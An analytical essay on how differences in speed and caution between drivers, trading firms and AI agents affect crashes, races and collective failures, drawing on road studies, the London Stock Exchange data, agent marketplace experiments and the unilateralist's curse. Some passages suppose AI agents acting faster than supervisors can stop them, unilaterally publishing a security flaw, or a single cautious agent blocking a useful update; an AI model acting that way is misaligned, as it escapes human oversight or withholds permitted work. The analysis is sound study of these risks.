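The newest studies cover far more road than Lave could, because companies now collect speeds from phones and navigation systems. They often find that variation in speed predicts crashes better than average speed does. The Institute for Transportation studied Iowa interstates with a 70 mph limit from 2013 to 2016, controlling for traffic volume and road features such as shoulder width. Where the standard deviation of speed was 1 mph higher, there were 27.8% more crashes and 47.4% more fatal or serious ones. Where average speed was 1 mph higher, there were about 5% fewer crashes and no detectable difference in fatal or serious ones, perhaps because traffic moves faster on better roads.

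These effects are large, but the Institute's standard deviation measures how much the average speed on a stretch of road, recorded each minute, varied over a month, not how much drivers' speeds differed from one another. Suppose half the cars on a busy road always drive at 60 mph and half at 80. The average is close to 70 in every minute, so the measured variation is near zero. If instead all the cars drive at the same speed, which is 70 when the road is clear and 20 in a jam, the measured variation is large. On a quiet road one slow truck can shift a minute's average, so the measure does reflect some differences between drivers, but it also reflects congestion, roadworks and snow.

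The standard deviation may also reflect the crashes themselves, because the Institute compared each month's crashes with speeds in the same month. On one typical rural stretch, the standard deviation was about 2.4 mph around an average of 67. If a crash slowed traffic there to 20 mph for a single hour, out of roughly 300 weekday daytime hours in the month, the standard deviation would rise to about 3.6 mph, which is more than the 1 mph increase in the headline result. Serious crashes tend to block a road for longer, so this could help explain why the link was strongest for them. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it makes the 47.4% hard to interpret as an effect of varied speeds.

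The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Speed Crash Modification Factors (CMFs) Using SHRP2 Roadway Information Database* (2024) is a much larger study, using about 46,000 crashes in Washington and North Carolina. Variation in speed was the most useful speed measure on rural highways and freeways. On urban and suburban arterials, the most useful measure was the difference between the average speed and the speed limit. Traffic on the arterials usually moved well below the limit, which suggests that congestion and junctions play a part there. The study has a similar limitation, because its speeds came from travel times recorded in five-minute periods, so the variation is largely variation over time.

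*Safety performance metrics for decision making*, a study of Georgia arterials, found that differences between speed percentiles were more informative about crashes than any single percentile. The Federal Highway Administration's *Research Utilizing SHRP2 Data to Improve Highway Safety* (2020) followed individual drivers along 100 stretches of urban and suburban arterials. Stretches where speeds varied more from trip to trip often had more crashes, especially crashes involving several vehicles, which should increase if drivers at different speeds get in each other's way.

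But the trips took place over several years, so a difference between two trips might come from the drivers or from the traffic they met. Adding speed to the existing crash-prediction model also didn't improve its predictions substantially, apparently because the model's data on traffic volume and road layout already contained most of the information that variation in speed could provide about an arterial.

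### Different limits for trucks and cars

A better test would be to change the spread deliberately and see whether crashes change. Some US states have come close to this by giving heavy trucks a lower speed limit than cars. If a wider spread causes crashes, a lower truck limit should increase them, unless slower trucks prevent more crashes than the wider spread causes.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Differential Speed Limits* (2005) sought data on rural interstates from 17 states for 1991 to 2000, but could use data from only nine. Some states kept the same limit for all vehicles, some kept a lower limit for trucks, and others switched between the two policies. For each state that switched, the study estimated how many crashes there would have been without the change and compared this with the actual number. It found no consistent effect. Speeds and crash rates tended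 to rise over the decade under every policy.

The Federal Highway Administration's *The Safety Impacts of Differential Speed Limits on Rural Interstate Highways* (2004) found that the effect of setting different limits for cars and trucks was inconsistent across states. Virginia raised its truck limit to match its car limit in 1994, while Arkansas and Idaho introduced different limits for cars and trucks in 1996 and 1998. Relative to the number expected, Virginia had more crashes than Arkansas but fewer than Idaho.

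The policies may not have changed the spread much, though. The researchers couldn't obtain separate speeds for cars and trucks, and the overall speed data showed no clear effect of the truck limits. Freedman and Williams (1990) had earlier compared 54 sites in northeastern states and found that trucks with a 55 mph limit, on roads where cars could do 65, drove no more slowly on average than trucks with a 65 mph limit. If truck drivers ignore the lower limit, comparing the policies doesn't test whether a wider spread of speeds is more dangerous.

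Separate speed limits for cars and trucks may affect the kind of crash more than the number. Harkey and Mera (1994) studied 26 sites in 11 states. Cars running into the back of trucks made up a larger share of crashes where trucks had a lower limit, while other collisions between cars and trucks made up a larger share where the limits were the same. One would expect a gap in speed to lead to more cars hitting trucks from behind, but these are shares of crashes, so they don't show which policy is safer overall.

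Researchers in Arkansas and Idaho reached opposite conclusions about separate speed limits for cars and trucks. In the University of Arkansas' *Study Shows Speed Limit Differentials Compromise Highway Safety*, the engineer Steven Johnson reports that separate limits increased both the variation in speeds and the number of vehicles passing one another. Johnson and a graduate student, Naveen Pawar, had measured speeds in five states. Johnson relied on "data from previous studies and simple logic" to conclude that more passing leads to more crashes. He thinks the main opposing argument, that slower trucks can brake and manoeuvre better, is probably correct too.

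In Idaho, the lower limit did slow trucks. Dixon, Abdel-Rahim and Elbassuoni (2012), in *Evaluation of the Impacts of Differential Speed Limits on Interstate Highways*, found that trucks averaged 65.6 mph after the change, while cars averaged 74.7. According to University of Arkansas researchers, trucks drive only 3 to 4 mph slower than cars when both have the same limit. If that was true of Idaho before the change, each car then overtook trucks two to three times as often. Dixon and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the 10 mph difference in limits reduced crashes by about 8.6%.

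This is the most interesting result from the truck limits because the average speed and the spread moved in opposite directions. It suggests that the benefit of slower trucks can outweigh the harm from a wider spread. But the result comes from one state, and the federal researchers' estimate for the same change in Idaho was less favourable, though it used only about two years of data from after the new limit came in.

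### When everyone speeds up

The best evidence on how average speed affects deaths comes from changes to the general speed limit. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph, and most did. In research reviewed by the Institute for Transportation, Baum and colleagues (1989) found 15% more deaths than expected on rural interstates in 38 states that raised the limit, and 6% fewer in the states that didn't. In Washington State, Ossiander and Cummings (2002) estimated 48 deaths a year on rural freeways, compared with 22 expected under the old limit.

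Not every study found an increase. In Ohio, the rate of fatal crashes on rural interstates didn't change significantly. Chang and colleagues (1993) found that deaths rose nationwide at first but that the effect faded after about a year. This fits the University of Arkansas study's suggestion that when a limit rises, some drivers speed up at once and others more gradually, so the spread of speeds widens for a while. Some of the early deaths might then be due to the wider spread rather than the higher speeds.

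But a temporary widening can't easily explain the results of the longer studies. Farmer (2017) followed 41 states for 20 years. Each 1 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 0.9% more deaths per mile driven on all roads, and 1.6% more on interstates and freeways. A 2019 review that combined 39 studies also found that higher limits were generally associated with more deaths.

Kockelman estimated in 2006 that raising the speed limit by 10 mph on high-speed roads in Washington State increased average speed by about 3 mph. Crashes became only 3% more frequent, but the chance that a crash would kill a vehicle occupant rose by 24%. Much of the harm from a higher average speed seems to come from crashes being more severe, so studies that only count crashes will tend to understate the importance of average speed relative to the spread of speeds.

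Lave disagreed with the usual reading of the 1987 speed limit change. He argued in Access Magazine that researchers should look at whole states, because the old limit had drawn police away from other work. In 1983, rural interstates took up 29% of highway patrol hours but had only 9% of deaths. Lave argued that a higher limit would free these officers and attract drivers from more dangerous side roads. He calculated that death rates fell by 3.4 to 5.1% across the states that raised the limit.

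Lave may be right about the states as a whole, although Garber and Graham (1990) found that in the typical state deaths also rose by about 5% on other rural roads, where he expected them to fall. Either way, his explanation depends on police and traffic moving to different roads, so it doesn't show that driving faster is harmless. Lave had also argued that a limit people are willing to obey reduces the variation in speed. But in most of the studies, deaths on the rural interstates themselves went up when the limit rose. They should have fallen if variation mattered and average speed did not.

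At the same average speed, a road with more very fast drivers will probably have more crashes, even if drivers have no effect on one another. It is still uncertain whether differences in speed cause further crashes through overtaking and queues. The multi-vehicle crashes on arterials and the cars running into trucks suggest that they do, but nobody has isolated the effect from road design and congestion. The evidence that average speed matters is stronger, particularly for deaths, so the road evidence doesn't support the claim that "variance kills, not speed". Applying the road findings to other settings, including AI agents, would first require knowing how an individual's risk changes with the trait in question, because the same reduction in spread can prevent harm or add to it depending on that relationship.

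## What goes wrong when fast and slow, or bold and cautious, agents meet?

On a road, differences in speed create encounters, and in Hauer's model doubling the difference in speed between two cars doubles the number of encounters. Software agents meet because they bid for the same asset, answer the same customer or edit the same file, which they would do at any speed. A difference in speed mostly determines which agent acts first and which acts on outdated information.

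The size of the speed gap therefore matters less than it does on a road. If a buyer accepts whichever offer arrives first, a seller that always replies sooner gets the sale, whether it is ahead by a second or a millisecond. Speeding up the slower seller doesn't change who gets the sale until it sometimes replies first.

The better-supported road finding, that speed is dangerous whatever other drivers do, also applies to AI agents. Just as a faster car goes further before its driver reacts, a faster agent does more before anyone can stop it. If a supervisor needs three minutes to notice a mistake, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute will take 30 more in that time, and one that takes 100 a minute will take 300. This risk would remain even if all agents were equally fast. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, judged that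 such systems were almost certainly already too fast for people to control.

### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shop for customers and others act for restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches a list of businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. If the purchase includes everything the customer wanted, the customer gains twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything is missing, the customer loses the money.

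Nearly every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a summary of the experiments, gives these shares:

| Model | Chose the first proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

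(A sixth model, Qwen3 14B, hardly ever managed to pay for anything.)

Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The models clearly prefer the first proposal, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the shares behind it are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had switched one purchase from the first proposal to the third, its ratio of first to third choices would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5.

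The paper also describes this as an advantage for "response speed over quality", which claims more than the experiment shows, because the paper doesn't report that the later proposals were better. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical, so a buyer would lose nothing by taking the first offer.

There is some indirect evidence that the habit harms customers. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor early proposals and accepted them. But total gain fell by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, which took the first proposal every time in the table above, so something else, such as difficulty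 in handling long lists, probably explains much of the decline.

Small differences in speed between sellers matter a lot in this market because the buyers behave alike. Nearly all of them take the first proposal, so a slightly slower seller can lose almost all its sales. If some buyers waited and compared offers, a slow seller with a better one would still find customers.

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more patient. The closest recent evidence concerns list order, not order of arrival. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, with the options shown in both orders. Five models chose the first-listed hotel 88 to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. These models were mostly small and weak, so more capable ones may not have this bias. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly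 favour options that come first.

Going first can also influence what others offer. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers took turns posting prices. The first price varied widely from run to run, but the other side's opening prices clustered around it, even though those agents had not yet posted anything and were free to start elsewhere.

A simple remedy is to make the buyer's agent wait until a deadline and then look at all the proposals together. In the list test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally often from each position, so a list might remove much of the advantage of replying first for these models. Qwen3 4B chose the third-listed business 57 to 67% of the time, so the list should be in random order. However, every customer would have to wait, including those who would have been happy with the first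 offer. And if the delay brings in many more proposals, the agents may choose worse, as they did with more search results.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The best measurements of what happens when algorithms compete on speed come from financial markets. Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer to sell a share at £100, and news arrives that makes the share worth £101. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms that saw the same news send messages to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if a purchase arrives before the cancellation, the first firm sells a £101 share for £100.

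Ordinary market records show only who won these races. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including attempts to buy or cancel that came too late. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in late 2015.

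Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A typical race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

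Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that these losses would occur even if all firms were equally fast. If several firms see the news at the same moment and use identical technology, the exchange still has to process one message first. With six such firms, one trying to cancel and five trying to buy, the cancellation is processed first one time in six.

In this model, the firm with the standing offer has an 83% chance of losing when all firms are equally fast, and it loses every time when it is slower than the rest. Most of the risk therefore exists without any difference in speed. The history of these markets also suggests this, because the races have continued as firms have become faster. About a decade before the study, firms measured their races in thousandths of a second, and they now measure them in millionths or less.

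Differences in speed do affect who loses money. Six firms won 82% of the races. They accepted the offer in about 80% of the trades made during races, but supplied the offer in only 42%. So on balance money moved from the slower firms to these six, particularly to four of them.

Budish and colleagues favour handling messages in batches, since the trouble comes from handling them one at a time. The exchange collects orders over a short interval and trades them together at a single price. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a lead of ten millionths of a second would matter only when news arrived in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, about once in 10,000 times. The firm would normally cancel in time, and the others would have to compete on price.

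Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17%. They base that figure on the measured profits of the races, not on a trial of batching. But batching makes everyone wait until the end of the interval, and the exchange has to change its rules for all its customers.

A rate limit, which caps how many messages each agent may send, would do little here. It can stop agents from flooding a shared system, but a race takes only one message from each firm. Delaying every message by the same amount wouldn't help either, because it would leave the order unchanged.

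AI agents that run on language models are the slower side in such races. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) examines 15 academic trading systems and finds that the most widely used, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes to decide. In that time, there were about four races in a FTSE 100 share. An agent with a standing offer would probably lose all four before it could reconsider. Slowness would hurt the agent even without faster rivals, because an order meant to limit its losses in a falling market could go out minutes too late.

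The delay comes partly from reasoning. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, notes that careful multi-step reasoning improves decisions but takes too long for the fastest markets, where a quick decision can be worth more than a slightly more accurate one. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) measured this trade-off in simulated emergencies, where the situation changes while the agent thinks. Counting response time lowered GPT-3.5's average score by 0.12 and that of the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.41. So better models can widen the gap in speed if developers improve them through longer reasoning. *Agentic Trading* describes a compromise in which a fast model makes routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model.

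### Cautious cars among human drivers

Caution is harder to measure than speed, but cars provide some data because automated and human drivers now share the same roads. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted one equation to recordings of both:

acceleration = (V(s) − v)/τ + β(u − v)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and V(s) is the speed the driver wants at a gap of s metres. The first term adjusts the car's speed towards V(s), more slowly if τ is large. The second term makes the car respond to the car ahead, more strongly if β is large.

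Some automated cars stopped 15 to 20 metres behind the car ahead, while most human drivers stopped less than 5 metres behind. But β, which reflects how strongly a driver responds to changes in the speed of the car ahead, was below 1 for most automated cars and above 1 for most humans. Automated cars can therefore be more cautious about distance but less responsive to speed changes. Two cars of the same kind could also differ more than the average automated car differed from the average human driver, so the share of automated cars on a road is a poor measure of how much driving behaviour varies there.

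In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) simulated how such differences affect a line of 100 cars. When the first car slows down a little and speeds up again, each follower passes on a slightly larger or smaller change in speed. These effects multiply along the line, so if each car enlarges the change by just 1.3%, it more than triples by the end.

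At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the change grew to about 3.5 times its original size in the worst 5% of simulations for the worst mixes. At 20 metres per second it grew to about 1.4 times, and at 30 to below 1.05 times. The worst lines had many automated cars driving one behind another. Alternating automated and human drivers partly interrupted the growth.

The order of the cars matters because a car's response depends partly on the kind of car it is following. If half the cars are automated and the two kinds alternate, no automated car follows another. If the automated cars drive in a group, nearly all of them follow another automated car, and their similar responses add up.

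The worst lines were those in which similar cars followed one another, which counts against the idea that mixing drivers is enough to make traffic unstable. Lyu and colleagues also cite Montanino and others (2021), who found that treating all vehicles as identical can exaggerate the instability of mixed traffic. But grouping automated cars would make traffic smoother if they damped changes in speed instead of enlarging them.

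Which kind of driver is more cautious also depends on speed. At 10 metres per second, automated cars left more time between themselves and the car ahead than humans did, which reduced the number of cars the road could carry. At 20 and 30 metres per second they left less time, which increased it. (Part of this may reflect where the data came from, because most recordings of automated cars at high speed come from motorways.)

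The simulation had a single lane and no crashes, so it doesn't show whether mismatched caution is dangerous. An automated car that brakes earlier than human drivers expect might get hit from behind more often. Records of who hit whom could test this fairly by comparing how many times per mile automated and human-driven cars are hit from behind on similar roads. The share of crashes in which the car is hit from behind is a poor guide, because it rises when automated cars avoid other kinds of crashes. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If automated cars are hit from behind just as often over the same distance but avoid half of the other 70 crashes, they have 65 crashes in all, and the share rises from 30% to 46%.

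Automated cars can also reduce differences in speed between vehicles. *A Simulation Study on Dynamic Speed Harmonization* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025) tested a control system that adjusted speed limits on a simulated stretch of Californian freeway to even out traffic before a bottleneck. When one car in ten was automated and connected to the system, the probability of a collision after an incident fell from 30.9% to 21.8%.

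The benefit was smaller when 50% or 90% of cars were automated. But variable speed limits can lower the average speed as well as the spread of speeds, so the study doesn't show which change prevented the collisions.

### Cautious agents and outdated work

Among software agents, caution usually takes time, so a mismatch in caution turns into a mismatch in speed. Suppose two coding agents edit the same file. The cautious one runs ten minutes of tests before saving a change. The bold one saves a change every five minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that the file is still the same when the cautious agent finishes its tests is

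e^(−10/5) ≈ 14%

The other 86% of the time, the cautious agent has tested a version that is no longer current. If it saves anyway, it may undo the bold agent's work or combine two changes that nobody has tested together. If it starts again each time, it needs about seven attempts on average, or 74 minutes of testing, to save one change.

Making the two agents more alike helps, but it matters which one changes. If the bold agent saved every 20 minutes instead of every five, the chance that the file stayed the same would rise to 61%. Cutting the tests from ten minutes to two and a half would have the same effect, but the cautious agent would then catch fewer mistakes.

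A common rule can prevent the damage without making the agents alike. The system could reject any change based on an outdated version, which protects the file, but the cautious agent keeps having to start over. Or it could let an agent reserve the file while it works. The cautious agent then finishes on its first attempt, but the bold one has to wait, and an agent that fails while holding a reservation blocks all the others until it expires.

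Most of the common protocols that companies have introduced for agents mainly specify how agents communicate. They don't specify how long a buyer should wait for offers or whose change to a file takes priority. Bansal and colleagues list several, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents. Google developed a third, for payments, with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

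A common format also makes it easier for very different agents to meet. Bansal and colleagues designed their own marketplace protocol so that a program following fixed rules could trade alongside a language model. Without rules about timing and priority, common formats could therefore lead to more encounters between mismatched agents. But a flaw in a common rule affects every agent that follows it.

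### When one agent is enough

In some situations the boldest agent decides for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. Every member wants what is best for everyone, but has to estimate whether the action would do good. If each acts on its own estimate, the action will happen more often than it should, because it takes only one member who is too optimistic. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

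An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose ten AI agents working for ten companies each discover the same flaw in a widely used program, and any of them can publish it. Publishing would help some users protect themselves but help attackers more, and its true value is −2. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. Each agent publishes if its estimate is above zero.

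With a standard deviation of 1, an estimate above zero requires an error more than two standard deviations above average, which has a probability p of 2.3%. The chance that at least one of N agents publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For ten agents, this is about 21%. If the standard deviation is 2, an error of one standard deviation is enough, so p is 16% and P is 82%. The average estimate is −2 in both cases.

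The number of agents matters just as much. With a standard deviation of 1 and a hundred agents instead of ten, the chance that at least one agent publishes is 90%. There are more chances for one of them to be wrong, even though none has become bolder or less accurate.

The standard deviation here measures errors, but lasting differences in caution between agents can have the same effect. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the agents' thresholds for acting average zero with a standard deviation of 1.7. The chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen agents publishes is again about 82%.

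Over many decisions, errors may cause a different agent to act wrongly each time, whereas differences in agents' thresholds for acting usually cause trouble through the same few bold agents. Their owners can find these agents and make them more cautious.

Higher average caution can compensate for a wider spread. When the standard deviation of the errors is 2, requiring an estimate above 2 instead of above zero brings the chance of publication back down to 21%. Better judgement also helps, because it makes the errors smaller. So average caution and capability matter a good deal even in this example, which seems to depend only on the boldest agent.

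The curse also works in reverse when every agent has to agree, because the most cautious agent then decides for everyone. Suppose the ten agents must all approve a security update worth +2, and each refuses if its estimate of that value is below zero. At least one agent blocks the update 21% of the time if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and 82% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. Requiring unanimous approval to protect against bold agents can therefore prevent useful actions as often as the original arrangement allowed harmful ones.

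### Ten agents with one estimate

Now suppose the ten agents that found the flaw all rely on the same estimate, perhaps because they run on the same model and have the same information. The chance that any of them publishes falls, but when one does, they all do:

| Estimates | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that all ten act | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
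| Independent | 1 | 21% | Almost zero | 0.23 |
| Independent | 2 | 82% | One in 100 million | 1.6 |
| Shared | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| Shared | 2 | 16% | 16% | 1.6 |

As with the forged invoices, sharing an estimate doesn't change the average number of agents that act. Whether sharing is safer depends on how harm grows with the number that act. Publishing a flaw does most of its damage the first time, so one shared estimate is much safer than ten independent ones. If the action were selling an asset, one seller might do no harm but ten selling at once might cause a crash, so sharing an estimate would be more dangerous.

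Manheim describes a related failure that no agent could cause alone. Each agent pushes a system in the same direction by an amount that would be safe by itself, but together they push it past a threshold. For example, if ten agents each add 1.2 units of load to a system that can take 10, the total is 12 and the system fails. Because the failure depends on the total load, the boldest agent matters much less than it does when its action alone is enough to cause the harm.

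### Deferring to the group

In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider several ways to lift the curse. One is for the agents to share what they know before anybody acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but communication takes time, and the agents may not know about one another. That seems likely for AI agents that belong to different companies. The dispute may also be about whether to share information, and an agent can't easily ask nine others whether to reveal a flaw without revealing it to them.

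Agents can also correct for the curse without communicating. Each agent considers what its estimate would mean if it were the highest in the group, since its decision only matters in that case. In an example where the typical value of an action is as large as the typical error, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. To make this correction, an agent needs to know roughly how many others could act, and it needs them to make the correction too. If nine of the ten agents with a standard deviation of 2 raise their threshold to 2 and one does not, the chance of publication is 32%, compared with 21% if all ten raise it.

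The third approach is to let the group decide, for example by vote. If the ten agents publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of publication falls from 82% to about 0.2%, while a good action worth +2 would still go ahead about 99% of the time. The vote works because the agents' errors are independent. If all ten share one estimate, they vote the same way, and the chance of publication is 16% with or without a vote.

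Deferring to the group has wider drawbacks. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepts the argument but points out that society often benefits from people who pursue ideas the majority thinks worthless. Most new businesses fail, but it is still good that people start them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a general rule of conformity.

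Armstrong argues that the unilateralist's curse matters most where society has no protection, as with new technologies, weak regulation and small risks of disaster. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. By the same reasoning, an agent can be bold in proposing a code change if someone will review it. An agent that can publish a security flaw or delete a shared database has no later check, so asking the group first is more likely to be worth the delay.

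## What happens when experimenters change the mix of agents?

The most direct test of whether differences between agents are dangerous is to change the mix and measure the result. Researchers have done this in two settings. In one, agents share something scarce, such as a server or a charging station, and do badly if too many use it at once. In the other, agents set prices for competing sellers, and customers pay more if the agents keep prices high together.

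The shared-resource experiments use a game in which, each round, N agents decide separately whether to use a resource that can serve C of them. If C or fewer use it, those who used it gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C use it, the resource overloads, and those who held back win instead. The game is hard for agents that think alike, because if they all expect low demand, they all use the resource and overload it.

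### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran this game with seven small language models and capacities from one to six. The models, versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, had 124 to 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's chatbots have. Johnson chose them because phones, cars and medical devices may have to run small models without an internet connection.

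Each model read a list of how many agents had turned up in recent rounds and predicted the next number. The experiment's software converted this prediction into f, the forecast chance that there would be room. It then combined f with the agent's disposition d, a number between 0 and 1:

chance of turning up = d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. An agent with d = 0.5 ignores the forecast and picks between the two options with equal probability.

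Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Population | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, with a C/N chance of turning up | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical models that learn by changing their dispositions | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
| 4 | Different models that learn | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
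| 5 | Different models that learn and form "tribes" with agents of similar disposition | 20 runs of 500 rounds |

When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, agents that flipped coins caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners caused the most. When it had room for more than half, Levels 4 and 5 did best and hardly ever overloaded it. The curves crossed when there was room for about half the agents (C/N ≈ 0.5), and Johnson found the same crossing point with 11 and 15 agents.

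Johnson concludes that diversity among models and learning both increase overload when resources are scarce. The paper recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software. But Level 1 is a poor stand-in for identical software. Its coin flips already match average demand to capacity, although the agents in the other experiments never learn what the capacity is. The flips are also independent, whereas seven copies of one model given the same numbers would all make the same forecast. Level 1 therefore differs from Levels 3 and 4 in several ways at once.

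Comparing Levels 2 and 4 isolates diversity, because the agents learn in both and only Level 2 uses identical models. When the resource was scarce, the identical models overloaded it more often, so diversity went with fewer overloads, the opposite of the headline. Some of the gap may come from simplifications in Level 2, which is a calculation, while Level 4 is a run of real models. The claim about learning holds up better, because groups of different models overloaded a scarce resource more often when the models could learn.

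### Average demand and herds

The crossing point may have little to do with diversity. Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so their average was 0.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, the formula makes their average chance of turning up exactly 50%, whatever the forecast. About 3.5 agents then turn up whether the resource can serve one or six. Learning could change this, but Johnson reports that average demand at Level 5 stayed around 3 or 4 even when capacity was higher.

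Seven fair coins have the same average demand. They can be compared with the tuned coins of Level 1:

| Capacity | Overloads with tuned coins | Overloads with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, where Johnson's curves also cross, even though fair coins don't learn, form tribes or differ from one another. At a capacity of one, Johnson's Level 5 agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for fair coins. So the crossover could arise mainly because the tuned coins' average demand changes with capacity and the other agents' doesn't. If so, the agents would have avoided overload when capacity was plentiful partly by leaving some of it unused.

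Johnson's explanation is that overload under scarcity follows the variance of demand, which depends on how many agents move together. Suppose a bloc of n agents always acts as one and turns up half the time. Its demand is either 0 or n, which is n/2 away from its average, so its variance is n²/4. If the blocs are independent, their variances add up. Level 5 agents usually formed two tribes of three and left one agent alone, which gives a variance of (3² + 3² + 1²)/4 = 19/4. A single herd of seven would give 49/4, so tribes limit swings in demand. In runs with 15 agents, forming tribes reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 6, but increased them by 8.9 points when it was 10.

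Larger swings in demand don't always mean more frequent overloads. If average demand is 3.5 and capacity is five, demand must rise well above its average to cause an overload. Seven independent agents then overload the resource 6% of the time, blocs of three, three and one do so 25% of the time, and a herd of seven does so 50% of the time. If capacity is only two, average demand already exceeds it, and the overload rates are 77%, 75% and 50%. The herd causes fewer overloads because all its members stay away half the time, but each overload is as large as possible. In this simplified case, at least, variance is a better guide to how severe overloads are under scarcity than to how often they happen.

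### Optimists and cautious agents

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, played the same game with commercial models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each agent a short description of its personality. In some groups, three agents with the same description shared a resource that could serve one:

| Description given to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
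|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Tuned coins would overload this resource 26% of the time, so the cautious group did about as well as they would.

The agents within each group all had the same instructions about caution, so differences in those instructions can't have caused the overloads. The agents also didn't need to act together to cause them. Mori and Johnson calculated that each group of three was equivalent to 2.88 to 2.98 independent agents. Three independent agents that each turn up 79% of the time would overload the resource as often as the optimists did. The average level of caution alone could therefore produce nearly the whole range of overload rates, from 25% to 89%.

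Cautious agents can go without the resource for long periods, which the overload rate doesn't measure. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents rarely tried to use the resource, and agents with the cautious description were often in this group. Their longest stretch without getting the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never got it in 100 rounds.

### Strong agents among weak ones

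The experiments above compare whole populations. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) changed the mix within a group of eleven agents step by step, with some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent chose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side gained a point while the others lost one. The last column below shows the variance of the group's combined choice, scaled so that 1 is the variance expected if each agent independently flipped a fair coin.

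| Strong agents out of 11 | Strong agents' advantage over weak ones, points per round | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | – | 2.59 |

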